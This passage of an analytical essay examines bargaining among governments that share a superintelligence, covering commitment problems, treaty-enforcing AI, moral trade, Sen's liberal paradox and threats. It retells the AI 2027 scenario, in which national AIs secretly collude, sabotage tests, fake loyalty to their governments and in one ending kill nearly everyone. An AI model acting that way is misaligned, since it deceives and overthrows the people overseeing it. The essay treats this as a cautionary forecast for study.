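That result is less reassuring for a shared superintelligence than for ordinary diplomacy. When Arvane and Belmere each gain 10, each of the other eight principals falls 2.2 behind the average of its rivals. Eight independent states might be unable to stop two others from building a canal, but eight fellow principals could order the servant not to dig it. If the servant instead benefits all ten equally, as in the last row, nobody gains on this measure. The average also matters little to a government that fears one particular neighbour. If Arvane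 worries only about Belmere, the other eight principals don't make a joint gain any more attractive to it.

Grieco took the fear of a partner's gains as given. Robert Powell explained it in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, states care only about their own wealth, but they still avoid deals that favour their partner when war can be profitable, because the partner may use its gains to attack. They cooperate when war would be unprofitable.

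Suppose everything Arvane owns is worth 100, and Belmere's extra income from the canal would raise its chance of conquering Arvane by 15 percentage points. Arvane would gain 10 from the canal but lose 15 on average from the added risk of conquest, so it refuses. If conquest were impossible, Arvane would accept and wouldn't care how much Belmere gained. On this account, if a superintelligence made attacks hopeless, governments would stop caring about relative gains unless they had another reason to. If it made attacks easy, even governments that had never minded a neighbour's success would start to care.

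### Which causes of war would remain?

Fearon gives three reasons why states choose a costly war over a settlement that both would prefer: private information, commitment problems and, less convincingly, issues that the parties can't divide. He considers the common explanation, that no world government exists to prevent wars, incomplete because it explains only why states are able to fight.

A superintelligence could greatly reduce the problem of private information. It could inspect both armies and, without revealing either side's secrets, tell the two governments whether a proposed settlement was better for each than war. But both governments would have to trust it. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats suspect that China's AI is secretly disloyal to China, and offer a set of tests that the Chinese can run themselves. When the tests find nothing wrong, the Americans suggest that the AI may have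 sabotaged them, and the talks make no progress. A superintelligence that both sides had helped to build would be easier to trust.

Indivisible issues are a smaller problem. Fearon thinks that when an issue seems indivisible, it is usually because of domestic politics, and Powell treats such disputes, like the one over the shrine, as commitment problems. Command over a superintelligence is a good example of a commitment problem. Arvane and Belmere could agree to hold sole command in alternate years, but whoever went first could order the superintelligence never to obey the other.

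Fearon's other main reason is commitment, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* considers the more important of the two before advanced AI arrives. The risk of war is greatest when one side expects to grow weaker. Suppose the tolls on the river are worth $100 a year for ten years, and a war now would decide who gets all of them. Each side has an even chance of winning and would lose $20 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $20 = $480 to each. Splitting the tolls evenly every year would give each side $500, so both prefer peace.

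But suppose Belmere is arming quickly and will have a 90% chance of winning a war next year. It could then expect $790 from fighting over the remaining $900 in tolls (0.9 × $900 − $20), so it would leave Arvane at most $110. Even if Belmere gave up all of this year's tolls to keep the peace, Arvane would get at most $210 in total. Arvane does better by attacking now, although both sides would be better off with the even split. Fearon points out that a rising power has every reason to offer concessions to avoid a war while it is weak. Belmere would gladly promise to keep splitting the tolls, but Arvane can't rely on the promise.

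### Can an obedient servant enforce a promise?

A superintelligence powerful enough to enforce the even split would prevent this war. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", so that parties who don't trust each other could still trade. It also expects the cost of arranging deals to be tiny compared with the gains.

Obedience makes it difficult for a joint servant to enforce an agreement between its principals. Suppose Arvane and Belmere order their servant to keep both of them splitting the tolls, and a year later Belmere orders it to stop. If the servant always follows the latest order, the agreement was worthless from the start, and Arvane should have attacked. If Arvane orders it to carry on, it must disobey one of them. Greater ability would not help, because the servant would have to restrain someone it obeys.

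One solution is a rule that the servant will enforce an agreement until every party agrees to end it. Ordinary contracts work this way, since the parties can usually cancel them together but not alone. Belmere could no longer end the agreement by itself, but the two governments could still correct a mistake that both recognised. The servant would also have to refuse orders to weaken the rule. Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that military AIs that refuse to overthrow a democracy are no use if they let someone illegally reprogram them to do it. He thinks such systems should reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and defend themselves against tampering.

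Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how an AI could enforce a constitution or treaty indefinitely. The parties would give the AI the goal of enforcing the text and the means to do it, and store copies of the AI in several places. As newer AIs learned and changed, the parties could reload the original to check that the newer ones still had the same goals. If two countries signed a treaty, each would also need to verify that all the other's military and police AIs would uphold it. Such verification depends on future advances in understanding what AIs' internal workings represent, which Forethought thinks possible in principle.

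Under any of these arrangements, the servant stops being fully obedient. It will refuse when Belmere asks for all the tolls, although Belmere agreed to this beforehand and may still think it was a good bargain. So a superintelligence can't both do whatever its principals say and reliably protect them from one another, and many principals would probably prefer the protection.

### When to make the deal

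Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that principals have the most reason to bind themselves to a deal while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) Forethought compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which is possible only before the lightning strikes.

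Suppose the world's future wealth will be 1,000, and two governments, Arvane and Belmere, each have an even chance of getting 990 or 10 if they don't make a deal. If they have logarithmic preferences, they value that gamble the same as a guaranteed 99.5, so both would much prefer to get 500 each. If Arvane's chance of winning rises to 90%, it will accept no less than about 625. Once Arvane is sure of winning, it has no selfish reason to leave Belmere more than 10. Governments with linear preferences would gain nothing from sharing even at the start, unless it saved them the cost of a conflict.

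One of Forethought's readers objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they no longer needed the other side. Forethought accepts that major powers would probably need AI to monitor and enforce deals between them. It also worries that people will make enormous commitments before they are wise enough to judge them. For individuals and private groups, it suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can stake and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. But a principal who regrets a deal could then argue that it should be cancelled on those grounds.

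### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* imagines a solution without such exceptions. In the ending with the Oversight Committee, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1. Its main goal is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, and this takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain it. The superintelligences also design chips that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. Both countries replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run AIs that must uphold the treaty, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home.

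This answers Arvane's objection to Belmere's promises, because neither government can order the AI to stop. But the story is also a warning, because the published treaty, which gives both countries nearly everything they want, is a decoy. China's AI has never cared about China, and it has secretly agreed to let the American side do as it likes on Earth in return for a share of the resources in space. Consensus-1 also enforces that secret bargain. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress mass protests, and the ruling party falls.

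In the scenario's other ending, the AIs of both countries are disloyal. They present Consensus-1 to the public as an AI whose goal is for America and China to flourish, but it later kills nearly everyone. The scenario is fiction, intended as a forecast rather than a recommendation, so it is not evidence about how a real treaty AI would behave. But it illustrates the risk of an enforcer that nobody can overrule, since a government that discovers a hidden flaw in such a system can no longer correct it. A rule that lets the parties cancel together reduces this risk, but it won't help if the flaw favours one of them, because that party will refuse to cancel.

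### Fear of domination and the wish to dominate

Governments that want power only because they fear conquest might accept a secure defence instead, as with the rival orders for the most warships. Drexler writes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that states can be kept secure from each other even when some have far more resources. He leaves the supporting argument for elsewhere and says the subject needs more study.

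Whether he is right depends on future weapons. Defenders had the advantage in the age of castles and in trench warfare, but Forethought notes that attackers eventually found ways round these defences. *AI 2027* describes hypothetical undersea drones that could find and follow every enemy nuclear submarine, which would let one side destroy the other's means of retaliation in a surprise attack. Forethought thinks star systems might be very easy to defend in the longer run. Each owner could then keep its territory indefinitely, which would make everybody safer but give them more reason to fight over how territory is first divided.

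If Arvane could order the superintelligence to switch off Belmere's defences, Belmere would have good reason to be afraid however strong those defences were. A principal that fears domination therefore needs the superintelligence to refuse certain orders from the other principals. All of the principals could have this protection at once, and a government that only wants security loses very little by accepting the same limits on its own orders.

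A wish to dominate is much harder to satisfy. If Arvane wants Belmere to obey it in everything and Belmere wants the same of Arvane, their orders contradict each other. The servant could let Arvane rule on trade and Belmere on religion, or let them take turns, but neither arrangement would give either government what it ordered. Offering Arvane something else in exchange for giving up its ambition would work only if Arvane wanted that thing more.

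The servant could let each principal dominate somebody else, with Arvane ruling the countries to the north and Belmere those to the south. Both principals might be content, at the expense of everyone they ruled. Forethought describes another possibility, where future rulers design the beings they govern to support them. Arvane and Belmere could then each have a billion loyal subjects without taking any from the other. Many people would find this disturbing. It would satisfy a leader who wanted devoted followers, but not one who wanted Belmere's existing people to submit.

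Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's principals would want to dominate the others. Forethought expects that people who seek and win absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or callous. If so, the desire to dominate may be more common among the principals than a survey of the general public would suggest.

### Could greater capability make compromise less likely?

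Greater capability makes winning more valuable. Forethought expects that once AI can rapidly improve AI, a small lead could soon become decisive. If two rivals' capabilities double every ten months, a three-month lead makes one about 1.2 times as capable as the other. If they double every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable, and if they double every week, about 8,000 times. Forethought therefore thinks that one country or alliance will probably become far more powerful than all the others.

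That lead might also be permanent. Past rulers died, made mistakes or lost power when new technology favoured their rivals. A ruler with a superintelligence might live indefinitely, foresee most threats and eventually have every technology there is to discover. Forethought adds that a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure its next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. Principals who share one superintelligence avoid a race to build the best one, but if any of them gained sole command, even briefly, that principal might never have to give it up.

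Rulers have also shared power because they needed other people. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future with advanced AI to countries whose rulers can neglect their citizens because the rulers' income comes from oil. Modern states usually need educated workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, who can strike, move away or refuse to fight. If AI did all this work, a government could ignore its people's demands and still be rich and well defended. *AI 2027* uses the same comparison and predicts that nearly all government revenue would come to depend on AI companies.

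The series is mainly about rulers and their own people, but a similar problem could arise between principals. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100 and war would cost each of them $20, so each prefers an even split to war unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 70%. Suppose $15 of that $20 is lost trade. If a superintelligence made everything each country used to import, war would cost each only $5, and a state that put its chance of winning above 55% would rather fight. Machines would probably do the fighting, too, so leaders would have fewer angry soldiers and grieving families to answer to. Fearon sets aside wars whose leaders enjoy the benefits while others bear the costs, but he considers them very important in practice.

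None of this makes conflict certain. Norway became rich from oil and remained a generous democracy, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Principals who share one superintelligence may also depend on each other in a new way. If it acts only when all of them consent, Arvane needs Belmere's agreement to get anything done, even if it has no use for Belmere's workers. AI security forces that refuse illegal orders could partly replace the check that human soldiers provide. Shulman thinks the motives built into such forces should reflect the whole range of interests and factions in a society. These protections must all be in place before the principals stop needing other people, because afterwards the strongest principal would have less reason to agree to them.

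Slower development would give them more time. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan from the team behind *AI 2027*. The United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, in which several companies in several countries would move cautiously towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan would spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

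A slower pace would make a three-month lead less valuable, which would weaken the case for attacking first. Reversibility would let governments correct a mistake like the one in Consensus-1. But it would also let a government that regrets the deal back out, so its rivals would need to be sure they would notice in time to respond.

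## Can opposed values be reconciled by trade?

Even an unbreakable deal has to offer each principal something it values, and principals may disagree about what is worth having. The range of deals they could all accept depends on what they disagree about.

Some values concern only one's own life. Arvane may want its people to keep a weekly day of rest while Belmere wants its own people to work, and the superintelligence can arrange both. Other values concern resources that nobody needs to live on. If Arvane wants to spend the two states' surplus on cathedrals and Belmere wants to spend it on radio telescopes, they compete for money and labour, but they can build both by dividing the surplus or waiting for it to grow.

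Values about how other people live are much harder to reconcile. If Arvane decides that Belmere's people must rest too, its order contradicts Belmere's, and more wealth won't help. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) gives the examples of a majority that wants your walls white and one "nosey" enough to insist that you sleep on your back. A preference is meddlesome if it is about how other people live and its holder keeps it even where their conduct does not otherwise affect the holder's life. By this definition, Belmere is not meddling if it wants Arvane to stop poisoning the river they share, but it is meddling if it wants Arvane to stop torturing Arvane's own prisoners, so a meddlesome preference can be admirable.

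### Trades between moral views

People with different moral views can sometimes each get more of what they value without persuading each other of anything. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to help people in poor countries, but he eats meat because it's convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

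Moral trade can work even between people who want exactly opposite things on one issue. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will largely cancel out. Both donors like the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000.

The swap can benefit both people even if their campaigns aren't equally effective. Let a dollar for gun rights be worth 1 to Rebecca and a dollar for Oxfam be worth x. If she thinks her side uses money twice as well as Christopher's, the two gifts together are worth 1,000 − 500 = 500 to her, and $2,000 for Oxfam is worth more if x is above a quarter. Even if she thinks the other side achieves nothing with its money, she should accept if x is above a half. The same reasoning applies to Christopher.

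Two principals could do this on a far larger scale. If Arvane orders the superintelligence to campaign around the world against whaling and Belmere orders it to campaign for whaling, they could both withdraw their orders and have it cure a disease instead, which each would prefer to the two opposing campaigns.

When no single swap suits both sides, a lottery or a payment can help, as it could with the shrine. Ord describes two people who could each spend a Sunday working alone on their own moral project, or achieve more by teaming up on one of the two. Suppose working alone is worth 10 to each, teaming up on one's own project is worth 18 and teaming up on the other person's is worth 8. Neither will agree to help the other for nothing, but tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 13 to each on average. Or the person whose project goes ahead could redirect some charitable donations to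 the other's favourite cause.

### Why moral trade is rare

Although such trades seem attractive, Ord finds "strikingly little" trade based on moral differences and blames a lack of trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats. She also has to trust that he would not have given up meat anyway, which even Paul may not know. Ord calls this counterfactual trust.

A superintelligence could help with both problems. It could monitor what each side does, and it could probably predict better than either friend what the other would have done without the deal. In a trade between principals, this again requires that neither can order it to skew the prediction. A government that already planned to close its slaughterhouses for its own reasons would gain by hiding the plan, because it could then sell the closure to someone who cared about animals.

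Ord gives some real examples of moral trade. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of people swap votes. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled that the swaps were legal. In 2012, a website called Repledge tried something closer to the gun example by matching donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and sending both to charity. It closed before any trades took place, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

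Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests further reasons why opposing campaigns don't agree to cancel their spending. Each may be overconfident about its own effectiveness, or unwilling to admit that the other side is more effective. Some also do work that the other side doesn't offset, such as running clinics. And people may donate partly to show which side they are on. A superintelligence could correct the overconfidence, but a government that campaigns against whaling mainly to impress its voters would gain very little from a private trade.

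### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's main example is a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most wild habitats disappear. They are racing to control the first AI that can outperform people generally, and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

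They could agree instead to remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They could remove insects where larger animals don't depend on them, and keep the majestic species, along with some of everything else for diversity. Lifelike robots could replace some animals for people who mainly enjoy the spectacle. Tomasik supposes that this would be worth about 60 to each side. Both sides gain because they care about different features of the same forest.

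But an ecologist with a 70% chance of winning would value the race at 70 and refuse this compromise. The welfarists would have to concede more, and Tomasik accepts that such bargains give more to the stronger side ("might makes right"). Some agents might refuse any division, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. He imagines one for which the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all available matter would give this agent only a quarter of the value of having it all, while a coin toss for everything would be worth half on average.

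If the ecologists and welfarists already shared a superintelligence, they might choose the same compromise over a long deadlock. But the superintelligence would then fulfill neither "preserve the ecosystems as they are" nor "end the suffering of wild animals."

### One galaxy for you, the rest for me

Forethought describes a trade in which both sides get almost everything they want. Most people in this example have fairly ordinary ideas of a good future, and one galaxy is plenty for them. A smaller group wants as much well-being in the universe as possible and doesn't mind where it is. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the minority gets every other galaxy within reach, giving up only one out of about 20 billion.

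This works because one side's preference can be fully satisfied and the other side doesn't care about location. Forethought lists other differences that could support trades in a technologically advanced society. Some groups may want habitable planets and others beautiful regions of space. Some may want benefits soon while others can wait, and some may accept risks that others won't, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Even a small minority could do well if others would give up little to provide what it wants. For example, if most people don't care about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, those who do care could pay them to.

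Checking that everyone respected the division would be difficult. Tomasik calculates that a message from the edge of our supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, would take 55 million years to reach the middle. He thinks a deal would be easiest to make before the first spacecraft leave. Under that deal, either each faction would get its own part of the universe, or all of them would agree on one compromise to spread everywhere.

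The division also depends on neither side minding what happens in the other's galaxies. The majority might be horrified if the minority filled its galaxies with minds that do nothing but feel the same pleasure forever.

### Goods that serve two views at once

Two groups with different values can sometimes use the same resources to serve both sets of values. Forethought calls the result a hybrid good. For example, a group that values only bliss and a group that mainly values wisdom could create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

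Suppose two groups with linear preferences each control half of the resources. If each works alone, it gets 50% of the value of its best possible outcome. A shared project is better for both only if it gives each more than 50%. The percentages in the table are invented to illustrate how much the result can vary.

| What the two groups want | Shared project | Value to each, compared with 50% alone |
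|---|---|---|
| Bliss; wisdom | A happy and wise society | 90% |
| Worship of a god; protected nature | Worship in protected forests | 80% |
| Two precise and different kinds of pleasure | Minds that feel a bit of both | 51% |
| Worship of one god; worship of a rival god | A temple to both | 0% |

The third row illustrates Forethought's main doubt about trade between linear views. If each group has worked out which arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of energy, and their answers differ, any mixture will probably be a poor use of resources on both views. In a short summary of the essay, Will MacAskill, who wrote it with Fin Moorhouse, lists this as one of the three big obstacles to moral trade after superintelligence, because by then wealth may have satisfied most people's limited desires and left them with the unlimited ones.

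The bottom row comes from Forethought's example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship is very important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob seem to have more in common than either has with Claudia, but they have less to trade, because both believe that nobody can worship two gods at once. Annie and Claudia could both get what they want if Annie held her services in a forest that Claudia wanted to protect. So two principals with very similar values can still find it hard to reach a deal if they care about the same thing but want it done differently.

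Annie and Bob can at least split the resources equally and live apart. That solution fails if Annie also wants Bob to stop worshipping a false god.

### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Sen used a story about a book to prove that meddlesome preferences can cause trouble even for very modest rules. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and either Prude or Lewd may read it, or nobody. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's account in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude thinks "less danger lies" that way. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would prefer that Prude had to read it. His last choice is that nobody reads it.

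One rule lets each man choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. A second rule, the Pareto principle, rules out an outcome if everyone prefers another that is available.

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd | Lewd would rather read it, and that is his decision |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd | Both would rather Prude read it |
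| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st | Prude would rather nobody read it, and that is his decision |

Every outcome breaks one of the rules. In Econlib's description, society prefers nobody reading to Prude reading, Prude reading to Lewd reading, and Lewd reading to nobody reading, which forms a cycle. More generally, Sen's theorem shows that no method of turning people's preferences into a collective choice can, for every possible set of preferences, both respect the Pareto principle and give at least two people the final say over one matter each.

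The theorem matters for a shared superintelligence because its principals might well give it these two harmless-sounding rules as standing orders: "Let each of us run our own affairs" and "never choose an outcome that all of us like less than another." If the principals also care enough about each other's affairs, the superintelligence will sometimes have to break one of the rules, however capable it is.

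### Should they trade, or mind their own business?

Many writers reply that Prude and Lewd should make a deal. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive such rights. Prude may refuse to read the book, but Lewd will then read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So Prude gives up his right and reads the book, which both men prefer to Lewd reading it. On this view the theorem poses no serious problem, since a person who can't bargain away a right has less freedom than one who can.

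As Cohen summarises it, Sen objects that the result is illiberal. Prude reads a book he dislikes, and Lewd skips one he would enjoy, because each cares so much about what the other reads. The deal is also hard to enforce, since once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would prefer not to read it either. A superintelligence could enforce it by monitoring Prude's reading, but that would intrude on his liberty.

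Later versions of the theorem have not removed the conflict. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when people describe and understand the same events differently. Some had hoped that allowing for these differences would soften the paradox.

Another reply is to disregard meddlesome preferences. If we count only what each man wants for himself, Lewd reads the book, because he wants to and Prude doesn't. Most liberal societies treat such cases this way. But the same rule would require us to disregard people who object to slavery in another country, since their own lives might be no different without it. Someone would have to decide which concerns about other people are meddlesome and which are matters of conscience, and Arvane and Belmere would each put their own concerns in the second group.

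A fully obedient servant can't make that decision for them. If Belmere orders it to stop anyone in Arvane from reading the book, the servant must obey, just as it would obey an order to build a bridge in Belmere. The principals could agree beforehand that none of them may give orders about life inside another's borders. Belmere might gladly give up its order under such an agreement if it cares more about keeping Arvane out of its own affairs than about the book, but otherwise it has no reason to sign.

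Arvane could also pay Belmere to tolerate the book. If Arvane values the freedom to read it at 10 and Belmere values a ban at 4, any payment between 4 and 10 leaves both better off. If Belmere values a ban at 15, it could instead pay Arvane to ban the book. Either way, the two can bargain over directly opposed preferences, provided that both are willing to put a price on them. But the payments reward whoever minds most, so Belmere has a reason to exaggerate its disgust and perhaps to encourage its citizens to feel more of it.

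### How common are meddlesome preferences?

There is little direct evidence about what people would stop others from doing. Surveys often ask people what they consider immoral, but many people disapprove of things they would tolerate. Laws are a better guide to what governments will try to prevent. Dozens of countries still punish sex between consenting adults of the same sex. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that most rich countries make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and which are arguably not very harmful to society. He uses the example to warn that a majority could ban things it hardly cares about, even if they matter enormously to a minority.

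These laws are imperfect evidence of meddling. Supporters of a drug ban may worry about paying, as taxpayers, to treat addicts. And a government that forbids something at home may care little whether foreigners do it, so the laws could overstate how often states would give a superintelligence orders about each other's people.

Evidence on refusals to trade is a little more direct, though it comes from unusual cases. Many of the Israeli settlers and Palestinians in the 2007 survey were absolutists, but they had lived through a long conflict over sacred land, so other moral disagreements may not produce as many refusals. Since absolutists may still exchange one sacred value for another, Tomasik concludes that a mediator would need more than one kind of thing to offer.

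### When more of other people's lives can be seen and changed

Meddlesome preferences cause few conflicts when people can't see or affect what others do. Belmere's government may dislike Arvane's citizens reading the book, but today it doesn't know who reads what and couldn't stop them without a war. A superintelligence could monitor what every person in Arvane was reading and remove every copy of the book overnight, so Belmere's government could turn its vague disapproval into an order.

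Advanced technology would also give people more to disapprove of. Forethought expects that people might enhance their bodies, copy their minds into computers or take many other forms. They might also design digital minds that enjoy their own servitude. Belmere may consider these minds slaves even if Arvane considers them a harmless convenience.

The number of possible clashes rises quickly with the number of principals. With three principals there are six ways for one to object to how another lives, and with ten there are 90. If each possible objection has an independent 5% chance of producing an order that the other principal will not accept, the chance of at least one such conflict is 26% with three principals and 99% with ten. If greater visibility raises that 5% to 10%, the chance with three principals rises to 47%.

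A capable enough servant can also end some of these conflicts. If Belmere objects to Arvane's eating meat because of how the animals die, the servant could produce identical meat without any animals, which would satisfy both. The servant could also keep news of Arvane's habits from Belmere, but that would help only if Belmere objected to hearing about the habits rather than to the habits themselves. Prude, for example, wants Lewd not to read the book, and Lewd's reading it in secret would not satisfy that wish. Animal-free meat also would not satisfy someone who thinks that eating flesh is wrong wherever it comes from.

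### Threats

If Belmere cares a lot about what happens in Arvane, Arvane can exploit that. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. An ordinary trade leaves both people better off than if they had never met, but here Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether or not he gives in.

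Suppose Arvane could build cruel farms at a cost of 1, and Belmere would rather lose 50 than see them built. Arvane demands 20 and commits to building the farms if Belmere refuses. If p is the chance that Belmere gives in, Arvane gains on average when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above about 5%. So a threat can be worth making even if it will very probably fail, and each failure leaves cruel farms that nobody wanted for their own sake.

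Alice could also threaten to stop doing something that Bob values. MacAskill is less worried about this kind of threat because a threatener can usually exert more pressure with the same resources by threatening harm. But he notes that the law today offers much less protection against threats to withhold a large benefit.

A few executed threats could outweigh a great deal of successful trade. In MacAskill's example, executed threats use 1% of all resources. If a bad counts as much as an equally large good, the value of the future falls from 100% to 99 − 1 = 98%. If bads count 100 times as much, the value falls to 99 − 100 = −1%, so the future is worse than nothing even if everything else goes perfectly.

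The gains from trade would disappear before that point. Suppose trade would raise the value of the future from 50% to 90% of the best possible. Let t be the share of resources that goes to executed threats, and w the weight of a bad compared with an equal good. The value of the future is then 0.9 × (1 − t) − w × t. The table shows the t at which threats cancel the whole gain from trade, and the t above which the future is worse than nothing.

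| Weight of bads against goods | Threats cancel the gain from trade | The future becomes worse than nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Much depends on the weight, which people disagree about. MacAskill's rough estimate is between 4 and 10, after allowing for uncertainty between moral views. On those figures, threats would have to use several percent of all resources to cancel the gain from trade, and nobody knows whether they would. Forethought says that it has not studied threats closely and that there is little public writing on them, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to make them.

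Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Those who care most about preventing suffering may be the least willing to make threats and the most willing to give in to them, and could lose most of their resources to those who care least.

### Can the principals rule threats out?

How the principals share command affects how easily they can threaten each other. If the superintelligence acts only when all of them consent, Belmere can forbid the cruel farms, so the threat is empty. If each government commands it alone within its own borders, Belmere can't interfere with what Arvane reads, but it also can't stop Arvane from carrying out its threats there. Dividing the galaxies would have the same effect on a far larger scale.

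Belmere could adopt a policy of never paying. If Arvane believes it, Arvane gains nothing by making the threat. But by the earlier calculation, Arvane has to be about 95% sure that Belmere would refuse to pay, and if Arvane carries out the threat anyway, Belmere has to let it happen. Arvane might also commit itself before Belmere announces any policy.

The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed using surrogate goals to deflect threats. Belmere would come to care about preventing some harmless event, such as the building of a particular kind of sculpture, as strongly as it cares about the animals. Arvane could then threaten to build the sculpture, and carrying out the threat would do no serious harm. The difficulty is making Arvane believe that Belmere really minds. If Arvane suspects the aversion is only a decoy, it will go back to threatening the animals.

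The principals could instead order the servant not to carry out threats. It would then need to tell threats from ordinary choices. One test is whether Arvane would build the farms if Belmere didn't care about them. Ord points out that moral trade can encourage bad behaviour, since someone with no concern for animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks people would stop offering to pay if they came to believe that the offers did more harm than good. A superintelligence might be able to tell whether Arvane built the farms for food or for money, but Arvane could build slightly more farms than it needed and claim that they were all for food.

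Human law has not solved this problem either. Courts punish blackmail and may cancel contracts signed under duress, but MacAskill observes that legal systems still allow threats that destroy a lot of value. This suggests that it is hard to define which threats to prohibit.

A simpler rule would let each principal name a few things that the servant must never do anywhere. Arvane would lose little by agreeing not to torture animals that it never wanted to torture. But such a list is a set of meddlesome orders, and Belmere might put the book on it. All the principals could accept a short list of horrors if each had something of its own to protect. If Arvane abhors nothing that Belmere might do, Belmere will have to offer it something else in return for its agreement, and Arvane will then have gained from its power to do harm without making a threat.
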